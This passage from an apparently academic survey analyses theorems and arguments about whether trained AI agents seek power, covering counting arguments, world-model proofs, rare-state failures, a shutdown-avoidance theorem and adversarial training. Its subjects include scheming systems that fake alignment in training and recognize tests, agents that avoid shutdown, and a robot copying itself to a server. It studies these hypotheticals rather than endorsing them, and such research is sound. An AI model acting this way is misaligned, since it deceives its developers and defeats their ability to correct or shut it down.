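Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* groups this theorem with the one about optimal agents, and the objection that permutations are "motivationally inert" applies to both. To conclude from either theorem that a trained agent will probably seek power, we have to assume that training doesn't strongly favour the orbit members that avoid power.

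Belrose and Pope (2024) criticize assumptions of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to an argument from a report by Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI system pretends during training to share its developers' aims while it pursues others. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, because it behaves well for strategic reasons, whereas an honest system needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

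Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. A neural network has to compute a fairly specific function to give correct answers on new data, but a network that has only memorized its training data can give almost any output on new data. So there are more networks that memorize, and by this argument training should produce one of them.

They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that fit all 992 has more than 430 million digits, and practically none of these functions gets even half of the remaining problems right. The trained network still generalized to new problems. Bad networks are possible, since Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these networks, even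 though they were often close to the good ones it finds.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that trained systems will have a separate place for a goal, where someone could swap one goal for another without changing the rest of the system. They think networks learn many habits suited to particular situations, which people may describe as a goal. In one of their examples, a hospital's computer gets a number of surgical plans from a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the computer considers enough plans, it may tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the administration, because training on ordinary medical plans wouldn't lead the classifier to give blackmail an extreme score. The computer is a best-of-k chooser, but Proposition A.11 doesn't cover it because the language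 model doesn't draw uniformly over outcomes.

The point about goals is weaker against Turner and Tadepalli than against Carlsmith. Their definition of retargetability can apply to the whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The policy doesn't need a replaceable goal, as long as training on a different reward would have produced a policy that behaves differently. Experiments could test whether changing the reward has this effect.

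#### Counting something else

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Training adjusts the parameters, and many different settings can compute the same function. Far more settings compute a simple function, such as a straight line, than a complicated one. If we count settings, we should therefore expect networks to generalize, as they do. So the failure of the argument about memorizing doesn't show that every counting argument fails.

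The reply saves counting in principle, but it makes the conclusion about scheming much harder to reach, because someone now has to estimate what share of the settings that perform well in training belong to schemers, and nobody knows how to do that. One participant also asked what counting still contributes once simpler goals get more weight. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

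Another participant answered that a system which already plans well and understands its situation can perform well in training with any goal, by scheming. Good performance then doesn't narrow down the goal, and a simple goal is no more likely to be a friendly one. This argument is better than the original count, but it assumes that the system becomes a capable strategist before training has shaped its goals.

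*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an online essay from May 2026, compares the problem to a geometric paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle is inscribed in a circle, and we want the chance that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. The question has no single answer until we specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, the share of dangerous goals depends on how we describe the possible goals and how training selects among them.

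A commenter objected that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of possible goals under almost any description without human values built in. The essay's author responded that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produces legs easily. The author granted that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train systems.

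That concession seems right, and it also applies to orbits, since no known training method picks evenly among the permutations of a reward function. But the memorization experiments show only that training has strong biases, and that these lead to good answers on new data similar to the training data. They don't establish that training is also biased toward goals that leave an agent indifferent to being shut down.

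#### Turner's reservations

Turner has come to agree with much of this criticism. When the second paper appeared, Turner still thought it was informative about agents that care about particular outcomes, such as how many diamonds exist, and more relevant to realistic training than the theorem about optimal policies. But Turner hesitated to publicize it, for fear of encouraging people to picture future AI systems as utility maximizers. In March 2024, Turner described both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted spending thousands of hours on them.

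In 2024, Turner judged that counting arguments provide practically no evidence that a language model will start to scheme merely because developers make it larger and train it lightly on human feedback. Turner explicitly excluded systems that developers train to act autonomously, and still worried about people turning models into agents and assigning them large projects.

The theorem's conditions are more plausible for agents of that kind. They choose among outcomes, they may be competent enough to reach them, and their users give them one goal after another. But users don't choose goals by permuting utilities, so whether such an agent usually has a reason to stay switched on depends on how many of the tasks people actually assign require it to keep running. We could find that out by looking at the tasks.

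## Proofs that agents competent at many goals must model their world

The retargetability proofs make no assumption about how well an agent performs. Another family of proofs assumes that the agent does reasonably well on a great many tasks, though it may fall short of the best possible result on every one. These proofs show that the agent knows how its environment behaves, in the sense that an observer can work this out from the agent's choices alone.

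### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe an environment as a network of variables, some of which cause others. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and the state of the network. An example is a doctor who estimates a patient's risk from their history. The decision can't alter the variables that affect the utility, so the theorem covers diagnosis and prediction but not steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do alter these variables.

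Suppose someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value or by choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows what changed but can't practise in the new conditions, like a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. Richens and Everitt require the agent's regret to be at most δ after every such change.

An observer who knows the utility function and the agent's policy after each change can then reconstruct the part of the network that affects the utility, including which variables cause which. If δ is zero, the reconstruction is exact except in rare, finely tuned environments. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

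The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing whether a patient has a fever, and a treatment leaves 80% of patients without one. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the treatment to a share q of patients and gives the rest something that always causes a fever. The chance of no fever is then 0.8q. A perfect agent switches its guess from "fever" to "no fever" when this chance passes 0.5, at q = 0.625. The observer can then divide 0.5 by 0.625 to get 0.8.

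An agent with regret of up to 0.1 may switch anywhere between 0.5625 and 0.6875, so the observer's estimate falls between 0.73 and 0.89. Repeating the procedure for untreated patients shows whether the treatment affects fever, unless the effect is too small to distinguish from these errors.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find policies whose regret is proportional to the model's errors.

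### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment is an MDP without a reward function. It has finitely many states and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent always sees its current state and can get from any state to any other.

A goal is a list of things to achieve in order, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the rooms in the opposite order. The depth of a goal is the number of items on its longest list. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less,

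chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success.

This standard is relative to the best policy's success rate. If the best policy succeeds 8% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must succeed at least 7.2% of the time, whereas an absolute tolerance ε of 0.1 would allow it to fail every time.

Let Pₛₛ′(a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem states that, for any n above 1, the policy of a non-randomizing agent determines an estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) with an error of at most

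|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and one proportional to 1/n.

#### Ten pushes at a stiff door

To extract a probability, the observer gives the agent pairs of goals and watches which one it pursues. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 70% of pushes, a figure the observer doesn't know. The observer asks for ten pushes and picks a number k. If the robot starts with action a, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it starts with action b, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot's first action is therefore a bet on whether the door will open more than k times. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one item for the first action and two for each push.

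| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Perfect robot bets on | Robot with δ = 0.5 bets on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | more than k | more than k |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | more than k | either |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | at most k | either |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | at most k | at most k |

The observer raises k from zero until the robot first bets on "at most k", then divides that k by the number of pushes. For a perfect robot, this gives 7/10, which happens to be the true value. A robot with a δ of 0.5, which may succeed only half as often as it could, must first make that bet when k is 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth. The published bound is looser, allowing an error of 0.2. With 1,000 pushes, the bound falls to about 0.02 for the same robot.

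Shorter goals can also work. The observer might let the robot choose between betting that the next r pushes will all open the door and betting that the next push will fail, which has a 30% chance. A perfect robot takes the first bet when r is 3, because 0.7³ is 34%, and declines it when r is 4, because 0.7⁴ is 24%. From those two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of a push opening the door is between 0.68 and 0.72. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proved that with pairs of bets like these, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, both for perfect agents and for non-randomizing agents with a δ below one half.

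#### Why the errors do so little damage

These proofs work even when δ is large because the observer can vary k. When k is near the true switching point, the two bets are almost equally good, and an imperfect robot may choose either. A little further away, the action gap is large and the robot has to choose correctly. Whatever the door's true probability is, some values of k on either side of the switching point have a large action gap.

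A bound on a single task doesn't guarantee that the agent models its world accurately. A robot that is ε-optimal at working in the loading bay can be completely wrong about the door if its work never takes it there. Its whole permitted loss can also come from one large mistake. When the bound applies to each of many goals separately, a serious mistake about any one probability sharply lowers the robot's chance of achieving some goal, and good results on other goals can't make up for it.

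### Agents with only one thing to do

Richens and colleagues prove that if all of an agent's goals concern the very next step, its choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities, even if it is perfect at many such goals. To get through a door in one step, a robot needs to know that pushing works better than kicking, but not whether pushing works 70% of the time or 7%. The proof uses an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever those effects are, so the agent's choices can't rule out any value between 0 and 1.

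A famous 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby has a similar weakness. They argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but Richens and colleagues point out that the proof counts a policy as a model even if it takes the same action in every state.

An agent with a single long-term objective reveals only a little about its environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) assume that an observer starts with no idea how the environment works and then learns which policy is optimal for one reward function. They prove that the observer gains exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is the number of states and *m* is the number of actions.

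With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible policies. Relabelling the actions shows that each is optimal in an equal share of environments, so learning the best policy for one task means learning which of 5²⁰ equally likely possibilities is true. That provides about 46 bits of information about the environment, whose full description takes 1,900 separate probabilities. By contrast, an observer can recover all 1,900, to any desired accuracy, from an agent that succeeds half as often as it could at every goal in a large enough class.

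### Agents that fail some goals completely

The weakness of the 2025 theorem is that its condition must hold for every goal. The theorem allows a low success rate, but if the agent has no chance at even one of the goals, δ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. The proof uses only the paired goals, so failures at other goals don't affect it, but a real agent will probably fail at some of the pairs too.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure on agents that each failed completely at some goals, and it still worked fairly well. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error in a probability was 0.066 with goals of depth 10 and 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps,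 it was 0.171 and 0.155 at the same depths. Longer goals hardly helped with the poorly trained agents, presumably because the procedure was accurately recovering their inaccurate models of the environment.

These agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The procedure had access only to their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of whether it can extract a model from behavior, but it leaves untested the more interesting claim that agents without a built-in model come to have one.

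*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the bound on every goal with a bound on the average across goals. The key step is a version of the earlier rule that an agent can take a worse action with probability at most ε/g. At k = 8, the wrong bet on the door succeeds 15% of the time and the right one 85%, so always betting wrongly would lose 82% of the achievable success. A robot that loses at most 10% of the achievable success can therefore bet wrongly at most 12% of the time. Where the odds are 51 to 49, the same limit doesn't restrict how the robot bets.

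With averaging, part of the permitted error no longer shrinks as the goals get longer. An agent could know 95% of the transitions perfectly, be badly wrong about the rest, and still have a good average. Nayebi accepts this and remarks that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

### Random choices, hidden states and off switches

An agent can hide more by randomizing. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets on the door always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes proved that the observer can still recover the probabilities from a randomizing agent whenever δ is below one half. For the door, with δ at 0.2 and 1,000 pushes, the error is at most about 0.022.

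Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that can't see which state they are in. The extension is odd because, after the opening bet, the robot can move entirely at random and still do as well as possible, since it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. It may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long, and that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

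Nayebi's treatment of hidden states seems more natural to me. The agent chooses between a bet on what it would observe after a given series of actions and lotteries with known odds. If it prefers the bet to a lottery that pays 60% of the time but not to one that pays 80%, its estimate of the chance of winning the bet lies between 60% and 80%. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical error is at most 0.15. Nayebi also shows that such an agent needs memory, because it loses bets if it treats two histories alike when an outcome is very likely after one and very unlikely after the other.

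The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and this assumption causes the most trouble for arguments about shutdown. In the loading bay, a robot that is off stays off, so the theorem doesn't apply. The ten-push procedure wouldn't work on an off switch anyway, because the robot could press it only once. Nayebi's bets under partial observation avoid the problem because each concerns a single run, so it can be about an action that nobody can undo.

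The environment must also be finite and its rules must not change over time, which excludes most settings where people would use a general agent. Harwood and colleagues also object that the class of goals is unnatural. For example, few people would ask a robot to open a door either at most seven times or more than seven times, and to signal in advance which it intends.

### Whether the agent uses the model

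Richens and colleagues conclude that any training method that produces a general agent must also produce a world model. How surprising this is depends on what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers everything from learned simulators to video generators, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. The theorem establishes a model in this last, weak sense. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

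An engineer who knows that the door opens 70% of the time could write down the right opening bet for every k and give the robot the list. The observer would recover 0.7 from the robot's choices, even though the robot looks up its answers and never predicts anything. A defender can reply that no one could write such a list for every goal in a complicated world, so a trained network must store the information more compactly, and a working model is a compact way to do that. I find that plausible, but it is an argument about how networks learn and isn't part of the proof.

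The procedure can also miss a model that the agent has. An agent that understands the door but plans badly may not meet the required bound. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent only has to choose nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, but the variant assumes that the agent has one.

None of these theorems predicts what an agent will want, because each takes the goal or utility function as given. For predictions about shutdown, an agent's world model matters most when the agent gets an untested goal, since an agent that understands its off switch could work out that being off would keep it from achieving that goal. But the agent might not use this information, and a bound on its performance on the tested goals doesn't extend to the new one.

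## Good performance on typical inputs and behaviour in rare high-stakes states

Developers usually judge an agent by its average performance in the situations it normally meets. An agent can score well on this measure and still fail badly in a rare state, like the robot at the alarm panel. A short formula gives the most it can lose in that state, which depends on how rare the state is.

### The loss a rare state can hide

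Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the performance difference lemma, which splits the difference in value between two policies into contributions from single choices. If one of the policies is optimal, the difference is the other policy's regret, and the lemma becomes

regret = E[ℓ(s₀, a₀) + γℓ(s₁, a₁) + γ²ℓ(s₂, a₂) + …].

Here ℓ(s, a) is the value an agent loses if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. E averages over the states the imperfect agent visits and the actions it takes, not those of an optimal agent.

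The proof proceeds one step at a time. The agent's first action loses ℓ(s₀, a₀) and leads to s₁, and later losses are discounted by a factor of γ. The same reasoning applies at s₁, s₂ and so on. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) gives the full proof.

The robot in the loading bay loses 0.09 when it moves to the shelves and another 0.09 for every step it stays there. With γ = 0.9, these discounted losses add up to 0.09 × 10 = 0.9, the regret we found before.

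No action is better than the best one, so none of the terms can be negative. Good choices in ordinary states therefore can't cancel a bad choice in a rare one, and no single state can contribute more than the total. Suppose a share p of runs start in some rare state, and the agent's regret averaged over all runs is at most ε. Then p times the loss in that state is at most ε, so

loss in the rare state ≤ ε/p.

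An agent that is optimal in every other state can reach this limit. If the state comes up only at step t, discounting raises the limit to ε/(pγᵗ).

Suppose the developers of the loading-bay robot have shown that its regret is at most 0.1, which is 1% of the 10 that a perfect robot earns per run, and that an emergency occurs at the start of one run in a million. The regret bound then allows the robot to lose 0.1/0.000001, or 100,000, in the emergency, as much as 10,000 perfect runs earn. If the most it can lose there is the 10 from that run, it can lose all of it in every emergency, which lowers its average earnings by only 0.00001. To rule this out by measuring average performance, the developers would have to show that the robot is within 0.0001% of optimal.

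Average performance restricts behaviour in rare states if the stakes are high enough. Suppose an emergency occurs in one run in a million, and the wrong choice in it loses a million units of reward. A robot with an average regret of at most 0.1 per run can then make that choice in at most 10% of emergencies. This limit holds only if the average includes the emergency and counts its full loss. If developers measure the average over a few thousand runs, the emergency probably won't occur in any of them, and a scoring system that counts a catastrophe as one more failed run understates the loss.

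Kakade and Langford studied a related problem in learning. An agent that learns from its own experience gets little practice in states it rarely reaches, even if a good policy would spend most of its time there. In one of their examples, an agent moves along a line of 50 states towards a goal at the right-hand end, but two of its three actions take it left. If it acts at random, it needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then it earns no reward, and every small change to its policy seems to make no difference, so it can't learn from its experience how to improve.

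One remedy is to start training runs in a wide range of states. If the emergency opens one training run in a hundred instead of one in a million, the same average regret of 0.1 limits the loss there to 10. But developers have to know about the emergency before they can start runs in it.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Testing for failures directly has a similar limitation. If a system fails independently with probability p on each test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, or 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 tests without a failure. At that rate, a system would fail about 30,000 times in 100 million uses. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

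The true failure rate may be far below the upper limit, or even zero. But a system that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and would then fail about 100 times in 100 million uses. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes a similar case, in which developers might pay people to closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions once the system is in use.

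#### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail test doesn't distinguish a system that nearly failed from one that was never close. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a given query has some probability of producing a bad output even if the model answers it safely on most attempts. The paper measures this probability for each test query and examines how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

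They assume that for the riskiest queries, −ln p follows a power law in the number of queries, where p is the probability of a bad output. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 0.03%, so that −ln p is about 8, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1.8%, so that −ln p is about 4. If −ln p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a p of about 14%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 37%. A developer could thus predict bad outputs before seeing any. In practice, they fit the power law to the ten highest values of p in the test set.

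Forecasts from 900 queries of how risky the riskiest of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information would be were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Another test covered power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. It used multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered under 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. On questions where no instructions in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of its highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. Forecasts of how often instructions would lead the model to give the bad answer were typically off by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones, was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

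These are good results for events that the tests never produced. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does with real tools, and the forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test set, whereas deployed models may answer billions of queries. More importantly, Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Such a forecast works if risk rises gradually from ordinary queries to the worst ones. If a model misbehaves only in response to one particular signal that is missing from the test set, there may be no near misses to extrapolate from.

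### A new off switch

An agent may also meet a state that never came up in training. Then p is zero and ε/p sets no limit, so predicting what the agent will do requires an assumption about its goals.

Experiments on goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, showed that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when all its training rewards are correct. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still played the game skilfully, but getting the coin and getting to the end had required the same behaviour in training, so the rewards had not distinguished between the two goals.

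Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from this ambiguity. They define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. For CoinRun, this set includes goals that reward getting the coin and goals that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn uniformly at random from this set.

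The agent now enters a new state in which one action is certain to shut it down. The other actions lead to other new states, some of them recurrent, meaning the agent can stay in them or keep returning to them. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative and that the agent gets the reward for shutdown only once. Let V be the number of times the agent can expect to visit a given recurrent state, with later visits discounted by γ. The proof uses the recurrent states for which V is greater than 1.

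1. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice. The reward for shutdown must then be higher than the reward for each of these recurrent states, since the agent could collect the latter more than once.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of them. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.
3. The swap changes rewards only in states that the agent never visited in training, so the new goal is still compatible with training.
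4. If there are n such recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n partners that favour staying on, and no two goals share a partner.

At least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour staying on, where n is the number of new rooms the robot can choose among and stay in. With nine such rooms, the share is at least 90%. A room counts if the robot can reach it within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, or within 459 steps when γ is 0.99.

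This applies Turner and Tadepalli's orbit argument to goals that have already passed through training, and it tolerates more error than theirs. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 and a room one step away gives 0.4 per step, for a total of 4 at γ = 0.9. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 50 and shutdown worth 0.4. An agent pursuing the swapped goal would have to misjudge its options very badly to shut itself down.

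Some of the conditions are demanding. If the agent received the shutdown reward at every later step, as the robot did in the earlier examples, the swap would no longer guarantee an advantage for staying on. Krakovna and Kramar require that the agent can't return from the new state to any state from training. Step 3 also requires the reverse condition, which they don't list, that no action available during training leads to the new states. Otherwise, a swap could assign a large reward to a new state that the agent could have reached during training but never did, and the agent's behaviour in training would no longer be optimal.

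#### The dispute over the random draw

In an online exchange with Krakovna, Turner objected that real networks don't learn goals in this way. His main evidence was a network that learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a region five squares wide in the top-right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network tended to head for the top-right corner and sought cheese more strongly once there.

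Turner had predicted roughly this, reasoning informally that training strengthens whatever regularly accompanies reward. A goal drawn at random from the compatible set would almost never produce this behaviour, because outside the training mazes a compatible goal can reward any square, and most such goals have nothing to do with cheese or corners. Turner also thought it misleading to say that networks such as language models learn a reward function and maximize it.

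Krakovna granted that learning a compatible goal was a strong assumption. She said the result was about standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant for language models, though some version might hold for those trained further with rewards. She also said the theorem only has to show that most of the candidate goals give the agent a reason to stay on, not predict which one it learns. Another participant added that an agent can behave optimally for a reward function without representing it internally. Turner accepted that power-seeking follows from the assumptions and still considered it fairly likely in future agents, but not because of this theorem.

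Krakovna is right that a prediction can hold for many goals even if nobody knows which one the agent has, but the theorem gives every new state a reward unrelated to anything the agent has experienced. Suppose developers train one robot to accept shutdown in a thousand different rooms and never give another robot an off switch. Both robots then encounter an off switch in a new room with nine exits. As long as the shutdown state itself is new, the theorem gives both the same 90% chance of avoiding shutdown. If networks generalize from similar cases, as the mouse did, the first robot should be much more likely to accept shutdown.

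### What past behaviour can rule out

An agent's behaviour remains hard to predict even if its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent maximizes a known utility according to its own causal model, and that the model is right about what each decision does in the training environment. Someone then changes the environment by fixing one of its variables. An observer can rule out a decision if some other decision is better under every causal model that fits what the observer has seen.

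In their example, a medical AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Among them, A always works and B works half the time. The system now has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone this blood pressure. The observer can't be sure the system will choose A, which seems the obvious choice, because the observer doesn't know how the system expects the drug to affect the other 60% of patients.

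If the system expects all of them to do well on A and badly on B, it believes A's success rate will be 80 percentage points higher than B's. If it expects the opposite, it believes B's will be 40 points higher. Both beliefs fit everything that happened in training, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

In a case like this, where the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the observer can never rule out a choice unless more than half of the training patients already had the blood pressure in question. Otherwise, the unknown responses of the rest could outweigh any difference between the treatments. A condition that came up once in a million training cases is hopeless if someone now imposes it on everyone. (If it merely comes up again by itself, as rarely as before, the system's model of it is correct by assumption.)

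Small imperfections in the agent make fairly little difference. If the agent notices only differences in utility greater than some λ, the better decision's guaranteed advantage has to exceed λ instead of zero. If the probabilities in the agent's model can be wrong by up to 10 points, the worst case for A goes from 40 points behind B to about 55. If the agent cares about a proxy for the patient's health that agrees with the real measure at least 90% of the time when the patient is well, the worst case for A is 64 points behind B.

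Missing information matters more. If the agent learns that blood pressure will change but not how, an observer can't rule anything out, even if the agent is perfect. Evidence from several environments narrows the possibilities. Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem requires agents to do well after every change, which is why an observer can learn so much about them.

### Too incompetent to seek power

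Good performance on ordinary inputs is consistent with power-seeking in a rare state, but equally consistent with failure there. Suppose the robot finds an unguarded server that it could use to copy itself, which takes 20 correct steps. At the 1% error rate of its usual work, it would succeed 82% of the time. If the unfamiliar surroundings raised its error rate to 10%, that would fall to 12%. The robot might also switch itself off by accident, and it would need skill to disable a switch that someone else controls.

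Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the most worrying failures, in which a system uses its intelligence against its users, are less hidden than they seem. A network develops the intelligence such a failure requires only by using it in training, so the parts of the network responsible must also have been active on ordinary inputs. Researchers who could read the network's internal workings might find those parts by studying how it processes ordinary inputs.

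This argument is reasonable for skills that only the rare situation calls for. It is weaker for general skills such as planning, which an agent may routinely use for harmless purposes and then use for a harmful one. In a small example, the CoinRun agent used the skills it had learned for reaching the coin to pursue something else.

### Scoring catastrophes separately

Good average performance is enough when no small number of decisions can do much harm, a situation Christiano calls low-stakes. If a system starts to behave badly in new circumstances, its developers can collect the new cases and retrain it before the damage adds up. They lose that opportunity if the system does something irreversible, such as permanently disabling an off switch.

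For those cases, Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016) proposed keeping two separate scores. One is the probability that the system ever causes a catastrophe, an event so bad that it must not happen even once. The other is the reward the system earns if it doesn't. A high average reward then can't make up for a catastrophe. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses a similar standard, also from Christiano, which requires a model to behave acceptably every time but to earn a high reward only on average.

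During training, a judge examines records of what the agent saw and did, and marks a record as catastrophic if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation it should have been able to handle. The records can come from simulations, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world. Before each real run, an adversary plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. If it succeeds, the agent trains on that record with a reward of −1 and the adversary tries again. The real run starts only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

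With unlimited time, the adversary could try every possible environment, and Christiano notes that a competent learner would then eventually stop causing catastrophes. A practical version would have to meet several conditions:

- The adversary has to find every kind of failure that the world could bring about. Christiano later imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day of searching would then get as far as the 16th failure and a year as far as the 24th, while the world would go on to find many more.
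- The judge has to recognize a catastrophic decision, even when a system more capable than any person makes it look harmless. Christiano suggests a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training.
- Some policy has to exist that never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. As a commenter pointed out, an environment could produce a terrible outcome regardless of the agent's actions, so the judge can't go by outcomes alone.
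- The agent has to behave in the simulation as it would in reality. A schemer that recognizes the contest as a test would pass it.

Meeting these conditions for even one dangerous state greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose testers know about the one-in-a-million emergency and can reproduce it faithfully. After 10,000 tests in that emergency without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate there is 3 in 10,000. Since the emergency comes up in one use in a million, that limit implies at most about 0.03 expected failures of that kind in 100 million uses. If testers couldn't reproduce the emergency, they would need about ten billion ordinary tests to encounter it 10,000 times on average.

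Very low failure rates are hard to measure, so *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* uses two substitutes: how often the system fails on inputs that people or programs designed to make it fail, and how hard it is to find another such input. Both can show that a system is improving, but neither gives the probability of a catastrophe in use, which also depends on how often such inputs occur naturally.

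The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explores ways to estimate the probability of a failure without first finding an input that triggers it. Such an estimate could cover failures that no adversary had found. To be useful for a one-in-a-million emergency, it would have to be accurate for probabilities too small to check by ordinary testing.

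## Proofs that inconsistent agents can be exploited

The proofs discussed so far compare an agent with the best it could do at some goal. Coherence arguments concern only whether an agent's preferences and beliefs are consistent, whatever its goal, and they measure inconsistency by how much a trader could take from the agent.

### Three cents a lap

The robot with circular preferences likes red batteries better than blue, blue better than green and green better than red. Suppose it holds the red battery and would pay slightly more than a cent to swap any battery for one it likes better. A trader offers it the green one for the red one and a cent, then the blue one for the green one and a cent, and finally the red one for the blue one and a cent. The robot accepts each time. It now has the battery it started with and 3 cents less. If it began with $9, it runs out of money after 300 rounds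 of these trades.

People can have preferences like these for understandable reasons. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The academic prefers the higher title when it means $500 less in salary, but prefers the money when the difference is $1,000. If a dean charges $20 for each change of contract, the academic returns to the original contract after three changes, having paid $60.

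This pump works only on an agent that treats every offer as if it were the last. Suppose the robot knows all three offers in advance, and the first two are free and the third costs a cent. It can predict that if it accepted the second offer, it would also accept the third, because it prefers red to blue by more than a cent. It would then have the red battery and a cent less, and it would rather keep the green one. So it accepts the first offer, refuses the second and pays nothing.

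Gustafsson gets around foresight by asking for the money first. The trader makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as the robot accepts one:

1. Keep the red battery and pay a cent.
2. Swap the red battery for the blue one, free.
3. Swap the red battery for the green one, free.

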